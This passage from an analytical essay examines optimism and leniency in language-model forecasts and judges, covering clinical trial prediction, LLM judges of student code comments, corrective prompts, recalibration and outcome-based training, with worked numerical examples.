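Wang and colleagues gave models more than a base rate. For each clinical trial, they supplied the results of about 15 similar completed trials. On questions about whether a treatment would beat its comparison, which made up over three quarters of the total, the extra information changed the macro F1 of o3-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by between −0.1 and +1.4 points. Some gains were larger. On a small set of questions about whether a trial would meet its goal, o3-mini's score rose from 68.4% to 76.9%, but on the later set of these questions it fell from 59.8% to 59.1%.

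When the similar trials led a model to a wrong answer, they were mostly relevant, but the model had not allowed for small differences in design. The same thing happened when models searched the web themselves. Qwen2.5-14B found a trial called MARVEL while predicting the result of one called MIRACLE, but did not account for MIRACLE enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded.

These scores measure accuracy, so the similar trials might have reduced optimism without improving the scores. Supplying a base rate also takes much less work than retrieving 15 trials, so it is worth testing separately. The rate must come from records that include the failures, as in reference class forecasting.

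### Judges that accept too readily

Optimism about plans may be part of a general tendency of models to accept whatever they check. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments written by six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones.

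The judges looked accurate because only about 8% of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. It would approve 94% of the comments when 92% were valid, which is only 2 points too many. The same rates would produce a much larger error with plans, which fail more often. If 40% of the plans were good, this judge would approve 83% of all the plans.

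The judges were checking finished comments rather than making forecasts, so this is evidence of a low approval threshold, not of an expectation that plans will succeed. Stricter judges were not necessarily better. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but recognised the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Its d′, which measures how well a judge separates valid from invalid comments, is 1.07. That is almost the same as the 1.08 of a judge that recognised 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones.

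Jain and colleagues propose two remedies. One is a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Requiring fewer votes would mostly make the panel stricter. A veto by a single judge might have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, and it would still have missed the 26% of invalid comments that none of the 14 judges caught.

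The other remedy estimates what share of a model's comments are valid, without correcting any single verdict. If g is that share, then

share approved = g × share of valid comments recognised + (1 − g) × share of invalid comments missed.

A judge with rates of 96% and 25% approves a share of comments equal to 0.75 + 0.21g. If it approves 94% of a model's comments, g is about 90%. Jain and colleagues estimate the rates of all 14 judges and the value of g for all 14 writers together, using human labels on some of the writers' comments to calibrate the results.

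With five of the six labelled models used for calibration, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 percentage points on average. Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement on the veto's error of 2.8 points, but 1.2 is an average over tests with one model each, while 2.8 is the largest error across six models. The task was also fairly easy, since five of the six models had shares between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing the average share of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

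### Warnings and strict prompts

If the cause is a low threshold, the simplest correction is to tell the evaluator to be stricter. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 in its instructions that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%.

They compare this fall with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But a warning that worked as intended would lower the answers about success and raise the answers about failure, which could leave the Skew unchanged. The test also had no outcomes to show whether the lower estimates were more accurate, and it covered only one model.

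A uniform fall of 3.6 points would not change the ranking of plans, and it would be far too small to correct the errors of 35 points or more on coding tasks. The strict prompt for research proposals had a much larger effect, but it also made models reject most of the sound ones. Both prompts specify the direction in which the evaluator should adjust its judgments but not the amount, so it may easily adjust too little or too much.

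### Recalibration when the plans change

Recalibration uses past outcomes to remove the average error from ratings, but the usual formulas keep plans in the same order. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments and picks the ten highest-rated ideas would choose the same ten before and after recalibration. The correction matters more when a plan must pass a fixed threshold, or when somebody uses the forecasts to set a budget.

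A formula fitted to old plans can also fail on new ones. In the earlier example, half of the plans were promising (a 50% chance of success) and half were weak (10%). Recalibration lowers evaluator B's forecast for every plan from 55% to 30%. If only 20 of the next 100 plans are promising, about 18 of the 100 will succeed, and the corrected forecasts will be 12 points too high.

Evaluator A does better because it separates promising plans from weak ones. Its corrected forecasts, 50% for promising plans and 10% for weak ones, stay accurate whatever the mix of the two. They would still become inaccurate if something outside the plans changed, such as a fall in investment that halved the success rate of promising ventures.

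The method of Jain and colleagues has a similar weakness because it assumes that each judge's rates stay the same, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Suppose a judge that used to catch 25% of bad plans catches only 15% of a new batch with subtler flaws, and still recognises 96% of the good ones. If 40% of the new plans are good, the judge approves 89% of them, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimate of 69% good. The error is large because the formula divides by the difference between the judge's approval rates for good and bad plans, which is only 0.21 here, so this kind of correction is least reliable for the judges that are worst at telling good plans from bad.

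### Training on outcomes

Training a model on the results of past plans can improve both its average error and its ranking, but the effect depends on what the training rewards. Suppose developers train it to minimise the Brier score. Adding an amount d to every forecast changes that score by

2d × signed error + d².

If the forecasts are 10 points too high on average, lowering them all by 10 points reduces the score by 0.01, so the training pushes the average error towards zero. Rewarding a model for choosing the better of two plans does not have this effect, because adding the same amount to both ratings leaves the choice unchanged. The same limitation applies to the models described earlier that learned from pairs of research ideas.

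Several recent examples of outcome training come from clinical trials. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) describes a system built on a language model that predicted the success of neuroscience trials better than the industry benchmarks companies often use to decide whether to proceed. *DeepImagine* (2026) breaks the difference between two trials into single changes, such as a different drug or number of participants, and trains models to predict the effect of each change. These models did substantially better than models trained to predict outcomes directly.

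Wang and colleagues also trained much simpler statistical models on results from about 7,300 past trials. On the later set of questions about whether a trial would meet its goal, the best of these scored 65.6%, while o3-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.5–59.8% without extra information. On whether a treatment would beat its comparison, the best simple model scored 65.0% and the three language models scored 68.8–72.5%. The simple models were also tested on newer trials than most of those they were trained on. Only 9% of the training trials had started in 2020 or later, compared with 88% of the trials in that test.

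None of these gains shows that signed error changed, because accuracy can improve while optimism stays the same or grows. To measure any change, researchers would need to compare signed error before and after training, using plans whose results came later than the training data.

Outcome training can even create optimism if the examples are unrepresentative. Developers may train on equal numbers of successes and failures to include enough of both. The model then learns to forecast about a 50% chance of success for a plan whose description fits successes and failures equally well. If only 9% of real plans succeed, the correct forecast for that plan is 9%, so the model is 41 percentage points too optimistic. Developers can correct this by multiplying the odds of every forecast by the real odds of success, 9 to 91. No such simple correction exists for a model trained only on plans that an organisation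 approved.
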